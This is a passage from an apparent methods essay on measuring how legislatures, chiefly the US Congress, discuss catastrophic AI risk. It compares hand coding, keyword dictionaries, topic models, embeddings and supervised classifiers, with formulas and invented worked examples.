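The drawback is that readers have to trust Leach's judgement. One person did the coding and the paper reports no agreement statistic, so readers can't tell whether a second coder would have found the same three themes. Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. To show that senators took up the industry's ideas, Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Leach also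 counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 people.

A researcher's starting point also affects which themes they find. Leach set out to study industry influence and regards much talk of AGI as hype. Catastrophic risk isn't one of Leach's three themes, although witnesses spent a good deal of the second hearing on losing control of superhuman AI. A reader who began with the four questions would have made catastrophic risk a theme, but might have missed AI nationalism.

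This method is too slow to cover the whole record. The six hearings averaged two and a half hours each. At that length, listening once to all 32,697 hearings in the CoCoHD dataset would take about 82,000 hours, or some forty years of full-time work, not counting the time to write memos.

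## Counting mentions and keywords

A computer can search every transcript in CoCoHD for a phrase in minutes, far less time than it would take to read them. Anyone with the same files can repeat the search, but interpreting the resulting count is harder.

### The Stanford AI Index

According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose 21.3% in 2024, from 1,557 to 1,889.

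This series counts each legislative session that refers to AI as one mention, however often the phrase comes up. The team searched parliaments' websites for "artificial intelligence" in the local language, usually in sections headed "minutes" or "Hansard". "Session" presumably means a single sitting or committee meeting, since Spain alone had 314 in 2024. A full day's debate on AI therefore counts the same as one remark in a debate on another subject, and the count can't rise any further if AI already comes up at every sitting.

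Stanford HAI lists the parliaments but not the translated phrases. It also gives no other search terms, so a session in which speakers said "AI" or "ChatGPT" but never the full phrase would apparently not count.

The records differ considerably from place to place. China's National People's Congress doesn't publish full proceedings, so the team searched only the premier's yearly work report, which limits China to one mention a year. The link for Belgium leads to the parliament of the Brussels region, and the link for Denmark leads to a legal database. The "75 major countries" in the chapter's highlights are, by Stanford HAI's count, 73 countries plus Hong Kong and Macao. The 73 include Gibraltar, the Isle of Man and the Cayman Islands. Spain's lead over Ireland (145) and Australia (123) may reflect keen interest in AI, or Spain may just publish the minutes of more meetings.

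Figures from different editions can't be compared directly either. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a web summary of the 2024 edition, gives 1,247 mentions for 2022 and 2,175 for 2023. The 2025 edition gives 1,557 for 2023, which is 28% lower, with a footnote about a slightly adjusted method and "minor differences from previous totals". Combining the older edition's 2023 figure with the newer edition's 2024 figure gives a 13% fall in mentions, whereas Stanford HAI found a 21% rise.

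Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) also counted mentions of the phrase in US committee reports. It found 48 in the first half of the 118th Congress (2023–2024), fewer than in the whole of the previous Congress. The final count for the 118th was 136, up 83.8% from the previous Congress. The two Appropriations committees accounted for 16 of the first 48. They deal with spending across the federal government, so some of those mentions may be only a line in a long report.

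The 2024 edition gives some idea of how often a match is only a passing mention, because it rates how much the regulations found with the same phrase focus on AI. AI was the entire focus of only 4 of the 25 US regulations from 2023. In the European Union, it was the focus of 2 of 32, and 17 mentioned it only in passing. Stanford HAI published no such ratings for parliamentary sessions.

### The 2026 edition

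Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no mention series. Neither the policy chapter nor its methods appendix explains the omission; a footnote about changed methods concerns laws. The chapter offers three other counts that bear on legislatures:

| Series | What counts as one | Figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National laws, G20 countries | An enacted law judged relevant to AI | 11 in 2025 |
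| US state laws | An enacted law whose final text contains "artificial intelligence" | 150 in 2025 |
| Witnesses in Congress | One appearance at a hearing mainly about AI | 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023, 102 in 2025 |

The national laws come from Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. Its software searches legislative websites for several terms, including "machine learning" and "algorithm", a language model judges whether each text is relevant, and Stanford HAI's team checks the results. The change of method had a large effect on the counts. Russia had 20 AI-related laws for 2016–2024 in the 2025 edition but has 5 for 2016–2025 in the new one. The US total fell from 27 to 25 even though the new period is a year longer.

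According to a footnote in the chapter, the tracker counts only state laws that contain the phrase, but Stanford HAI writes in the appendix that it also added laws from MultiState's tracker even if they lacked the phrase. The phrase is also a weak test of whether a law is about AI. For example, the 2025 edition profiles a $1.26 billion Massachusetts act on government information technology that allots $25 million, or 2%, to bringing AI into state government.

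The witness series is the most careful of the three. Researchers searched the titles and descriptions of hearings for AI-related words and then checked by hand that AI was the central focus. They found 107 hearings with 425 witness appearances, about four per hearing, so the series mostly tracks the number of hearings. (The appendix gives a cut-off of 30 January 2025, which must be a slip, since the chart includes 102 witnesses for 2025.)

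Industry's share of the witnesses rose from 13% in the 115th Congress (2017–2018) to 37% in the 119th, which began in 2025. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although the "other" category, which includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, has 38%. The 13% probably represents very few people, because the published percentages could come from as few as 23 witnesses, three of them from industry.

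These figures all measure attention to AI, not risk framing. Sessions on data-centre jobs and on human extinction each add one to the total. Witnesses' affiliations don't show framing reliably either. Altman, for example, is an industry witness, but he once warned about human survival, in a passage Blumenthal read out. Stanford HAI sorts the hearings' witnesses into 12 subject areas, but catastrophic risk isn't one of them. The June 2025 hearing on China would presumably fall under "national security and defense", along with Tokuda's question about losing control.

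### Choosing the words

To measure talk of risk, researchers need a dictionary, a fixed list of words and phrases to count. They usually start with a few seed terms they can think of, such as "extinction", "existential risk" and "loss of control". People are surprisingly bad at coming up with these terms, even if they use search engines every day.

King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a highly selective college, to imagine 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare". They had to list keywords that would pick out the posts about Obamacare and leave out the rest. They could look at a sample of posts, and the typical participant listed eight words. Together they listed 149 different words, 66% of which appeared on only one person's list. No two lists were the same.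 When King and colleagues repeated the exercise with the Boston Marathon bombings, 59% of the words appeared on only one list.

Almost all the words were clearly relevant once someone had suggested them. People are good at recognising useful words but poor at recalling them. Psychologists have also found that thinking of a few words from a set makes the others harder to recall.

The choice of list also substantially changed the average tone of the posts collected. King and colleagues collected posts with each participant's Boston list, then scored every post by adding up its positive and negative words. After the bombings, many people in Boston switched from #BostonBombings to #BostonStrong, so a list without the newer hashtag would miss a more hopeful part of the conversation.

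Political vocabulary is especially prone to this because people on different sides choose different words. King and colleagues give the example of supporters who say "marriage equality" where people once said "gay marriage". A dictionary of AI risk terms written by safety researchers would probably pick up witnesses who talk like safety researchers and undercount politicians who use their own words, such as Crane with "engineering our own destruction". Terms can also change meaning. "Superintelligence" was a reasonable seed term until an executive order in September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the US administration's name for AI in general.

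### Finding the missing words

King and colleagues' remedy is to have a computer suggest words and a person choose among them. In outline, a researcher studying AI risk would train a classifier, software that learns from examples to sort texts, to distinguish AI passages that contain a seed term from those that don't. The classifier's mistakes are the useful part. If it puts a passage without a seed term in the seed group, the rest of the wording must be similar, so the passage may well express the same idea in other words. The software lists the words that set these passages apart, and the researcher keeps the good ones.

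A simpler way to rank candidate words is the weighted log-odds ratio, which Burt Monroe, Michael Colaresi and Kevin Quinn proposed in 2008. Suppose a word appears a times in the seed passages, which have A words in total, and b times in the other AI passages, which have B words. Then

δ = ln[(a + α) ÷ (A + α₀ − a − α)] − ln[(b + α) ÷ (B + α₀ − b − α)]

z = δ ÷ √(1 ÷ (a + α) + 1 ÷ (b + α))

Here δ compares the word's odds in the two sets and is above zero if the word is more typical of the seed passages. α is a small number of imaginary extra appearances, proportional to the word's overall frequency, and α₀ is the sum of these over all words. Without them, the formula would fail for any word that is absent from one set. Dividing δ by its standard error gives z, which stays close to zero when there is little evidence.

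The following counts are invented, with A = 20,000, B = 980,000 and α₀ = 1,000. The word "paperclips" comes from a thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips.

| Word | Seed passages | Other AI passages | δ | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| humanity | 40 | 400 | 1.55 | 9.4 |
| uncontrollable | 12 | 30 | 2.93 | 8.6 |
| paperclips | 2 | 0 | 10.75 | 0.5 |
| safety | 60 | 2,940 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

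Ranking by δ would put "paperclips" first on the basis of two appearances, and ranking by z corrects that. "Safety" scores zero because it is equally common in both sets. "Humanity" has the highest z, but it would probably be a bad addition to the dictionary because it appears 400 times outside the seed passages, and many of those uses may be about how AI will benefit humanity. A high z shows that a word is distinctive, but someone has to read a sample of its appearances in context to judge whether it is a reliable sign of catastrophic risk.

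### Removing false matches

Reading keyword matches in context quickly shows that some have other meanings. "Catastrophic" is common in discussions of wildfires and health insurance, and computer scientists speak of "catastrophic forgetting" when a model loses old skills while learning new ones. "Extinction" is a term in wildlife policy, and "takeover" usually refers to a company.

Researchers can avoid many false matches by counting phrases instead of single words, or by requiring an AI term in the same speaking turn. They can also exclude known false matches, though it's better to blank out the phrase "catastrophic wildfire" than to drop every passage that mentions wildfires, because a senator might compare the dangers of wildfires and AI. Exclusion lists can't identify when a speaker is denying a risk or reporting what someone else said.

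The passages from the previous section make a useful test. Here is how a dictionary of just three words, "existential", "extinction" and "catastrophic", would handle ten of them:

| Passage | Dictionary match? | Invocation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokuda: "a bit existential" | Yes | Yes |
| Hassan: "so-called catastrophic risks" | Yes | Yes |
| Blumenthal in July 2023: "human extinction" | Yes | Yes |
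| Lofgren: "existential risks" to the nature of society | Yes | No |
| Spencer: colleagues who spoke of "existential risk" | Yes | No |
| Publishers: an existential threat to local newspapers | Yes | No |
| Crane: "engineering our own destruction" | No | Yes |
| Alstott: "a pandemic killing millions" | No | Yes |
| Beall: "mutual destruction" | No | Yes |
| Kokotajlo's statement | No | Yes |

Only three of the six matches are invocations, and the dictionary misses four of the seven invocations. These are deliberately awkward cases, so the results don't measure how well such a dictionary would do on ordinary transcripts. But they show that a total can be misleading, because the dictionary gets seven of the ten passages wrong and still produces a total of six, close to the true total of seven. The three false matches nearly offset the four misses.

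A longer keyword list would catch some of these statements. "Destruction" would catch Crane and Beall, but also economists talking about "creative destruction". "Kill" would catch Alstott, if the software also accepts "killing", but also Atkinson's assurance that AI isn't going to kill us. Only a phrase taken from Kokotajlo's own statement is sure to catch it, and a phrase that specific might never match anyone else.

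### Counts and rates

Even a perfect dictionary would give misleading trends if the amount of speech changed. Congress heard 18 witnesses at AI hearings in 2022 and 131 in 2023. If the amount of talk grew in proportion, the number of risk words would have risen about sevenfold without any speaker becoming more worried. Researchers therefore divide the count by the number of words or speeches, which is called normalising. In this invented example, the count rises while the rate falls:

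| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk words in AI hearings | 120 | 300 | +150% |
| All words in AI hearings | 2 million | 7.5 million | +275% |
| Risk words per million words in AI hearings | 60 | 40 | −33% |
| Speaking turns with a risk word | 90 of 10,000 (0.9%) | 270 of 30,000 (0.9%) | None |
| Risk words in AI hearings per million words in all hearings | 1.2 | 3.0 | +150% |

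The last row assumes that Congress's hearings contain 100 million words in each year. Talk of AI risk more than doubled as a share of everything said in hearings, but fell by a third as a share of the debate about AI, because Congress spent much more time on AI overall. A campaign group could truthfully cite the increase, and a sceptic could truthfully cite the fall.

The table has a row for speaking turns because one person can distort a word count. A witness who says "extinction" twenty times in one five-minute turn adds twenty to the word count but only one to the turn count. For catastrophic risk, the share of turns is probably the better default if the software has divided the transcript correctly. Wrongly combining turns would lower the total and could cause two warnings to be counted as one.

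Stanford HAI's 1,889 mentions are a raw count, not adjusted for how many sessions each parliament held, so a country can rank higher just because its parliament met more often.

### Why researchers still use dictionaries

Despite these faults, a critic can see exactly what a dictionary does, which is harder with more sophisticated methods. Someone who thinks that "existential" brings in too many passages about newspapers can remove it and run the count again. King and colleagues make a similar point about sorting texts by keyword. It may produce more mistakes than a statistical classifier, but it's much faster, and people can understand the reasons for the mistakes and fix them by adding or removing words.

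Dictionary counts are also repeatable, because the same list applied to the same files always gives the same number. Searches of live websites don't guarantee this. Stanford HAI had to cover fewer countries in its 2025 count of laws because it had trouble accessing some legislative databases. To let others check a count, researchers should save the texts and publish the word list, including the exclusions.

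Keyword counts suit questions about the words themselves, such as when members of Congress began to say "existential risk" and which committees heard the phrase first. Keywords are also hard to avoid altogether because, as King and colleagues point out, researchers often use them to choose the documents that they then analyze with more advanced methods. A keyword list used for this purpose should be broad, since a reader can discard a false match in a minute, but later stages of the analysis can't recover a passage that the search missed.

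## Topic models and text clustering

Topic models and clustering software group texts that share vocabulary or meaning. They need no labelled examples and no word list, whereas a keyword search finds only the words that someone thought to include. A researcher then reads part of each group and names it. These methods suit a first look at thousands of speeches that nobody has read, but they work badly for a subject that comes up rarely.

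### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced the best-known topic model, usually shortened to LDA. It starts from an imaginary account of how people write. A topic is a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and a document is a mixture of K topics. To produce a document:

1. Draw the document's topic shares, θ₁ to θ_K, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. The shares add up to 1, and a low α concentrates them on a few topics.
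2. For each word position, draw a topic z according to those shares.
3. Draw the word itself from topic z's word probabilities, β.

The probability that any given word is v is therefore

Pr(word = v) = Σₖ θₖ × βₖ(v)

Suppose a speech is 70% security topic and 30% health topic, and "virus" has a probability of 1% in the security topic and 3% in the health topic. The probability that any given word of the speech is "virus" is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.016. When "virus" does appear, the chance that it came from the health topic is 0.009 ÷ 0.016, or 56%.

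People don't write speeches this way, but the account is useful because software can work backwards from the actual speeches, searching for the shares and word probabilities that would make them most likely. The researcher has to choose K beforehand. The model ignores word order, so it treats "humans control AI" and "AI control humans" as the same document. Blei and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use the word "topics" to help intuition and make "no epistemological claims" about them, a caveat that also applies to a chart line labelled "AI risk".

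LDA takes no account of who spoke or when. The structural topic model, which Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, in *stm*, explain along with their software for it, adds that information. If X holds a speech's party, chamber and date, step 1 becomes

θ ~ LogisticNormal(Xγ, Σ)

Here γ contains the estimated effect of each predictor on each topic's share, and Σ allows the shares of different topics to be correlated. A researcher could use the model to estimate, for example, that a China topic takes up 12% of Republican speeches and 8% of Democratic ones.

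The model can also let the words within a topic differ between groups:

β ∝ exp(m + κ(topic) + κ(group) + κ(topic and group))

Each word has a baseline rate m, which the κ terms raise or lower. Within the China topic, one party might use "win" more and the other "treaty", which is closer to framing than anything in plain LDA. But preparing the text can remove rare words that signal a frame before the model runs. In their worked example, Roberts and colleagues drop words that appear in too few documents, with the threshold set at 15. This would remove "paperclips", which appears only twice in the earlier example.

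### BERTopic

Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, reversed the order of work: the software groups the texts first and looks at their words afterwards.

1. A language model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A program called UMAP compresses the lists, because distances between very long lists tell little.
3. Another program, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups of passages. It makes each group a cluster and leaves passages that fit nowhere as outliers.
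4. A formula scores the words in each cluster, and the top scorers describe it.

The score of word t in cluster c is

W = tf(t,c) × ln(1 + A ÷ tf(t))

where tf(t,c) is the word's count in the cluster, tf(t) is its count across all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster.

Embeddings can place "We may build something we cannot switch off" near a passage about loss of control even if the two share no vocabulary. But BERTopic normally puts each passage in a single cluster, so a five-minute speaking turn on chips, China and extinction gets one label.

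Researchers often choose between topic models by coherence, a score for how often a topic's top words occur together. Grootendorst calls such scores proxies for a subjective judgement, and a high score can go to a poor model. *Decoding Legislative Discourse* (Andrei, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared two versions of BERTopic on House Foreign Affairs Committee hearings from 2021 to 2024. In an early round, the setup with the best composite score produced only two clusters, one with 2,718 passages and one with 127, and Andrei discarded it.

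The final ordinary version found 46 topics. A "zero-shot" version, which first tries to match passages to candidate topics, found 98. The candidates came from an earlier BERTopic run rather than from an expert. The two versions had almost equal combined scores for coherence and distinctness, 0.88 and 0.87. The ordinary version left about 800 passages as outliers and the zero-shot version nearly 1,000, in each case more than the largest topic contained.

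Andrei also reran both versions on 100 random splits of the data. The topics kept 69% of their top words in the ordinary version and 80% in the zero-shot version, but agreement between runs on which passages belonged together was no better than chance. An error in matching passages between runs could explain this odd combination. If the result is right, the clusters are too unreliable for labeling individual hearings.

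### Topics and frames

Because these methods group texts by subject or wording, speakers who frame the same subject differently usually end up in the same topic.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates on AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that party families differed more in the political meaning they gave the subject than in how much they discussed it. A chart of topic shares would make those parties look nearly alike because it doesn't measure framing.

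Some researchers use topics as stand-ins for frames. *Topic modeling for frame analysis* (2022), which examines 12 climate frames in Indian and US media, defends the practice provided that researchers define frames as connections between concepts, use texts about a single theme, and check the topics against frame analysis. *News Frame Analysis* treats topics as parts of frames and uses software to group them into "packages". For AI, a package might join a topic about losing control with one about international agreements, but only if the model finds a topic about losing control.

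### When 2% of passages concern catastrophe

In a hypothetical corpus of 10,000 passages about AI, each 100 words long, 200 (2%) invoke catastrophic risk. If a researcher fits LDA with 20 topics, the average topic accounts for 500 passages' worth of text.

Whether catastrophe gets its own topic depends roughly on how much that would improve the fit across the whole corpus. If a separate topic raised the log-probability of each word in the 200 catastrophe passages by 0.3 on average, the gain over 20,000 words would be 6,000. Splitting a health topic of 1,000 passages into hospitals and drug discovery might gain only 0.1 per word, but over 100,000 words that comes to 10,000. The health split would therefore take priority, even though it is the weaker distinction.

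The model then assigns the catastrophe passages to whichever topics best match their other words. Warnings about engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and a race with China share most of their vocabulary with ordinary discussion of national security. That topic is likely to be large in American records, since *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that the US Congress emphasised defence in its AI debates more than the other legislatures in the study did.

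Suppose the security topic has 1,500 passages, including 130 of the 200 invocations. As a measure of catastrophic risk, the topic has a recall of 65% and a precision of under 9%. Its size is also a poor measure of trends. If invocations in the topic doubled to 260 the next year while passages on drones and export controls fell by 130, the topic's size wouldn't change.

The topic's list of top words wouldn't reveal the problem either. With 20 clusters averaging 50,000 words each, if "security" appears 1,200 times in the cluster and 2,000 times overall, BERTopic's formula gives it a score of 1,200 × ln(1 + 50,000/2,000) ≈ 3,910. "Extinction", with 40 of its 50 appearances in the cluster, scores 40 × ln(1 + 50,000/50) ≈ 276. The reader would see "security", "China" and "military", and name the topic accordingly.

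BERTopic is more likely to separate the 200 passages because its clusters can be small. But a passage about a pandemic may lie far from one about machines that hide their goals, and BERTopic treats passages with no close neighbors as outliers.

Fitting more topics may help, although *Modeling Political Discourse with Sentence-BERT and BERTopic* (Mendonça and Figueira, 2025) found that narrow topics in tweets from the 117th Congress dissolved quickly while broad themes stayed stable. Filtering the corpus first seems more promising. For example, a broad keyword search that kept 1,000 passages, including 160 invocations, would raise the share of invocations from 2% to 16% but miss 40 others.

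### A risk cluster in the UK Parliament

In the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, Ajda Pretnar Žagar of the University of Ljubljana describes an attempt to map British debates on AI. The project took ParlaMint's UK speeches from 2015 to July 2022 and kept the 1,025 that contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

More than 250 of them came from 2018. Some of that spike reflected substantive work on AI, including a House of Lords committee's report and a £1 billion deal for the industry. But AI had also become a catchphrase. One MP listed "machine learning, AI, the internet of things and so on" among the tools of a fourth industrial revolution.

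Many speeches mentioned AI only as an example, and the rest of their text could distort the results, so the project kept only the sentences that mentioned AI. This made close reading harder, and Pretnar Žagar had to keep going back to the full speeches. Single sentences can also produce clusters that have little to do with policy. When *Sentence-Level Topic Modeling with Lexical and Contextual Evidence* (2026) applied a sentence model to a 2020 debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, some of the 20 topics consisted of interjections, personal accusations or claims of achievement.

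The British project turned each sentence into an embedding, plotted the sentences on a two-dimensional map and divided them into clusters. The map had no clear gaps, so the team set the number of clusters to four by hand. The clusters covered healthcare, data protection, Brexit and industry. None was about risk, but Parliament may still have discussed it, because with only four clusters, sentences about a small subject are placed in a cluster about something else.

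To update the data, the team collected debates from Hansard, this time choosing those with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title. That added 501 speeches from 40 sessions between December 2022 and April 2024. The team again kept only sentences naming AI and redrew the map. Healthcare and data protection remained, a broader mix of EU and defence matters replaced Brexit, and a new cluster of fairly recent sentences concerned the risks of AI. Pretnar Žagar reads this as an encouraging shift in the debate and notes that it coincided with the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

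The change in selection rule could explain a good part of the rise in risk's share. The old rule included any speech that mentioned AI, while the new one includes only debates about AI, where members have time to discuss what might go wrong. Suppose risk always makes up 10% of AI sentences in debates with AI in the title and 1% elsewhere. If a fifth of the older sentences came from such debates, risk would make up 2.8% of the old data and 10% of the new, even though no member had changed how they talk.

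The sentences' dates can't settle the matter, because the old rule for choosing speeches stops in July 2022 and the new one, which chooses them by title, starts that December. The data therefore contain no period covered by both rules. The same problem affects the project's list of words typical of each year, on which the summit stands out in 2023. Pretnar Žagar calls the 2022 results less reliable because they mix the two sources, but the 2023 and 2024 results come entirely from the second source.

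Some evidence suggests a real change, though. The older data included speeches from 2018 that dealt with AI at length, and if members had discussed risk then as they did in 2023, some sentences from those speeches should have joined the new cluster. Most likely, the discussion did change and the new rule exaggerated the shift. The team could check by applying both rules to the whole period. Even then, a cluster about "risks" could consist largely of sentences about deepfakes and biased software, so someone would still have to read it to see whether members were discussing catastrophe.

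### Reading 20 articles per topic

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, offers a simple way to do that reading. The paper is about share prices, but its check on topics would work just as well on hearings. Shen fitted LDA with 18 topics to 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained at least one AI term and one risk term. Shen chose 18 after comparing 16 possible topic counts on coherence, variety of words and stability between runs. Some topics still mixed unrelated words, including one that combined words about jobs with words about patients.

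For each of the 18 topics, Shen took the articles in which it was the largest topic, ranked them by that topic's share and reviewed the top 20, for a total of 360 articles. An article qualified if its title clearly named a harm from AI, or if at least one full paragraph explained how AI creates or increases a harm. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, applied the same rule separately, and Shen reviewed the disagreements and made the final decision. Shen kept the 14 topics that had at least five qualifying articles. The other four had three, three, one and zero.

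Five out of 20 is a lenient standard, since three-quarters of the articles in a retained topic may have nothing to do with AI risk. The top 20 are also a topic's most typical articles, so they don't show what the rest of the topic contains. For hearings, it would be better to add 20 random passages and have two people label them using the codebook's definition of an invocation.

In the 2% example, such a random sample from the security topic would contain fewer than two invocations on average, and would contain five or more only about one time in 40. Researchers using this audit would almost certainly reject the topic as a measure of catastrophic risk, and they would be right to do so. But they wouldn't recover the 130 invocations in the topic, because the audit only tests whether the label fits.

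This happened when Shen matched the 14 topics to seven categories of AI risk by comparing embeddings of their top words with the categories' definitions. No topic gave any weight to "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", although one article's headline reported an AI pioneer's concern about human extinction. The "misinformation" category drew on a single topic, about politics and regulation, and its series rose with news of the Bletchley Declaration, the AI Safety Summit statement that warned of catastrophic harm. Anyone who went by the category names would conclude that the newspaper had covered concerns about fake news but not about AI safety.

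### Word embeddings and climate speeches

Embeddings can also show how a group of speakers uses a particular term. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identifying Partisan Framing of Climate Change* (Van Matre, Krakoff and Fullerton, 2025) uses them to trace denialist, fatalist and solution-oriented language in congressional floor speeches from 1987 to 2017. It appears in the May 2026 issue of the *Policy Studies Journal*.

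Their technique, "à la carte" embedding, builds a vector (a list of numbers) for a term as a particular group uses it. The software takes the n words found near the term in, say, Republican speeches from one year, looks up each word's existing vector u, averages them, and multiplies by a correction matrix A:

v = A × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n

The software learns A from a large body of text. A reduces the influence of very common words, which would otherwise dominate the average. The method needs relatively few examples, so it can handle a single party in a single year.

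Researchers can then compare v with the vector of a word typical of denial, such as "hoax". The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For example, suppose each vector has only two numbers and "hoax" is (1, 0). If one party's vector for "global warming" is (0.6, 0.8) and the other's is (0.28, 0.96), their similarities to "hoax" are 0.6 and 0.28, so the first party uses "global warming" in contexts more like those of "hoax".

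Van Matre and colleagues found that Republicans increasingly used denialist language, especially around "global warming", while Democrats focused more consistently on solutions. Fatalistic language rose gradually in both parties. *Emotions on the agenda?*, Van Matre, Fullerton and Krakoff's conference version of the work, reported little difference between the parties on fatalism.

Applying this to AI would take more than changing the search term, because the meaning of "AI" has shifted. "Global warming" referred to much the same thing throughout those 30 years, but "AI" has referred to factory robots, then chatbots, then agents. The words around it would have changed even if attitudes had not. The climate study's sources include a Wikipedia corpus, and a study of AI would need recent text, in which "alignment" and "hallucination" have their AI senses.

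The comparison words would have to change too. Fatalism means believing that nothing can be done, but many people who warn of an AI catastrophe are asking Congress to prevent it. Someone who dismisses the risk is more likely to say "hype" or "science fiction" than "hoax". The method also averages nearby words, so "AI will kill us" and "AI won't kill us" produce almost the same vector, and it can't reliably separate endorsement from rejection. Hearings, unlike floor speeches, would also need separate vectors for members and witnesses.

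Rare talk is a problem here too, because it barely changes the average. If 98% of a party's uses of "AI" scored 0.10 for similarity to catastrophic language and 2% scored 0.80, the average would be about 0.11. The vector also covers the whole party, so it can't be used to identify the hearing where someone gave a warning.

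## Classifiers trained on hand-labelled passages

In supervised classification, people label some passages using the codebook, then researchers train a classifier on those labels and use it to label the rest of the corpus. The classifier gives every passage its own score instead of averaging over a whole party. Unlike a topic model, it detects categories the researcher has defined, so it can find a rare one if the labelled passages include enough examples.

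### From labels to a decision

One method turns each passage into numbers called features, which can be counts of words and phrases or an embedding. A simple model then learns how much weight to give each feature. The alternative is to fine-tune a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. A transformer has already learned general English from a large body of text, and fine-tuning adjusts it to the labelled passages.

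In logistic regression, one of the simplest models, passage i has features xᵢ and gets a score between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·xᵢ + b))

Training searches for the values of w and b that minimise a loss, which is high when the model is confidently wrong:

L = −(1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ [c × yᵢ × ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) × ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Here n is the number of labelled passages, yᵢ is 1 for an invocation and 0 for anything else, and c is the extra weight on invocations. Fine-tuning usually minimises the same loss, with the transformer producing pᵢ.

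The weight c matters when invocations are rare. If they make up 1% of passages and c is 1, a model that gives every passage a score of 0.01 has a loss of only 0.056, even though it doesn't distinguish between passages. Setting c to 99 gives the two classes equal total weight and raises the same model's loss to 4.57.

Weighting also inflates the scores, because it multiplies the odds by c. When c is 99, a score of 0.5 means a true probability of about 1%, and a score of 0.9 means about 8%. Anyone who wants to read the scores as probabilities has to divide the odds by c first.

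The researcher then picks a threshold, the score at which a passage counts as flagged, using labelled passages that played no part in training. In this invented example, those passages include 100 invocations and 9,900 others:

| Threshold | Invocations flagged | Others flagged | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 90 | 210 | 90% | 30% |
| High | 60 | 15 | 60% | 80% |

The low threshold makes sense if someone will read every flagged passage. It would work badly under the any-passage rule, because a hearing with 300 passages and no invocations would get about six false flags. Even with the high threshold, more than a third of such hearings would get at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. After fixing the threshold, the researcher tests the classifier on a third set of passages, taken from hearings that were not in the first two sets.

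### Finding enough examples

Most legislatures rarely discuss specific AI issues. *Meeting the Coming Wave* found that speeches on AI and work made up less than 1% of all parliamentary speeches even in 2026.

If 1% of passages are invocations, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about 20, though the number could easily be 12 or 28 by chance. Labelling the sample at a minute per passage would take about 33 hours. If the researcher sets aside a fifth of the passages for testing, the test set will have about four invocations. With four, measured recall can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. To find 200 invocations this way, the researcher would have to label about 20,000 passages, which would take more than 330 hours.

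A broad keyword search makes the labelling far more productive. Suppose a corpus of 100,000 passages contains 1,000 invocations, and the keywords match 600 of them:

| | Passages | Invocations | Labelled | Invocations found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword match | 5,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 120 |
| No match | 95,000 | 400 | 1,000 | About 4 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | About 124 |

The same 33 hours now produce six times as many invocations, but these make up 6% of the labelled set, compared with 1% of the corpus. A classifier that had learned only the keyword list would find 120 of the 124 invocations in the labelled set, a recall of 97%, but only 60% of those in the corpus. Researchers therefore need to record that each matching passage had a 1 in 5 chance of selection and each of the others a 1 in 95 chance. They need these figures to weight the sample back to the corpus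 and estimate the classifier's recall there correctly.

Four examples are also too few for a classifier to learn the wording that the keywords miss. Active learning can help find more. The researcher trains a first model, scores the unlabelled passages, has people label those with the least certain scores, and trains again. If 30% of the 500 most uncertain passages were invocations, one round would add 150 examples.

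Active learning picks the passages the model is least certain about, so it misses those the model is confidently wrong about. Kokotajlo's "we may not notice until it is too late" could score 0.01 in every round and never be selected, so it's worth adding some random passages each time. Weighting can't correct the actively selected sample afterwards, because passages outside the uncertain group had no chance of selection. The simplest solution is to use the passages from active learning only for training and to draw the test sample separately, with known selection probabilities.

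### Splitting by hearing

Many researchers split labelled passages into training and test sets at random. With hearings, this makes the test too easy. If each hearing contributes ten labelled passages and a fifth of all passages go into the test set, almost every test passage will have others from the same hearing in the training set. Some of these will be near-copies, such as the written version of a witness's spoken testimony. A model trained on one piece of Krishnamoorthi's interrupted remarks about *The Matrix* could classify the next piece by the film's name.

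All passages from a hearing, spoken and written, should therefore go into the same set. When labels compare two texts, the training pairs should exclude every test text. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, for example, set aside 100 texts for testing and trained only on pairs that included none of them.

A model can learn the wrong cues even when the data is split by hearing. If most of the labelled invocations come from the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's 2023 hearings, the model may learn to recognise Blumenthal, the subcommittee or that year's talk of ChatGPT. It could then flag Blumenthal's routine remarks and miss Crane's question to a House panel in 2026. The test scores would not reveal this if the test set included other hearings from the same series. A better check is to hold out an entire committee, then a year, then the most frequent speakers, and see how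 far the scores fall.

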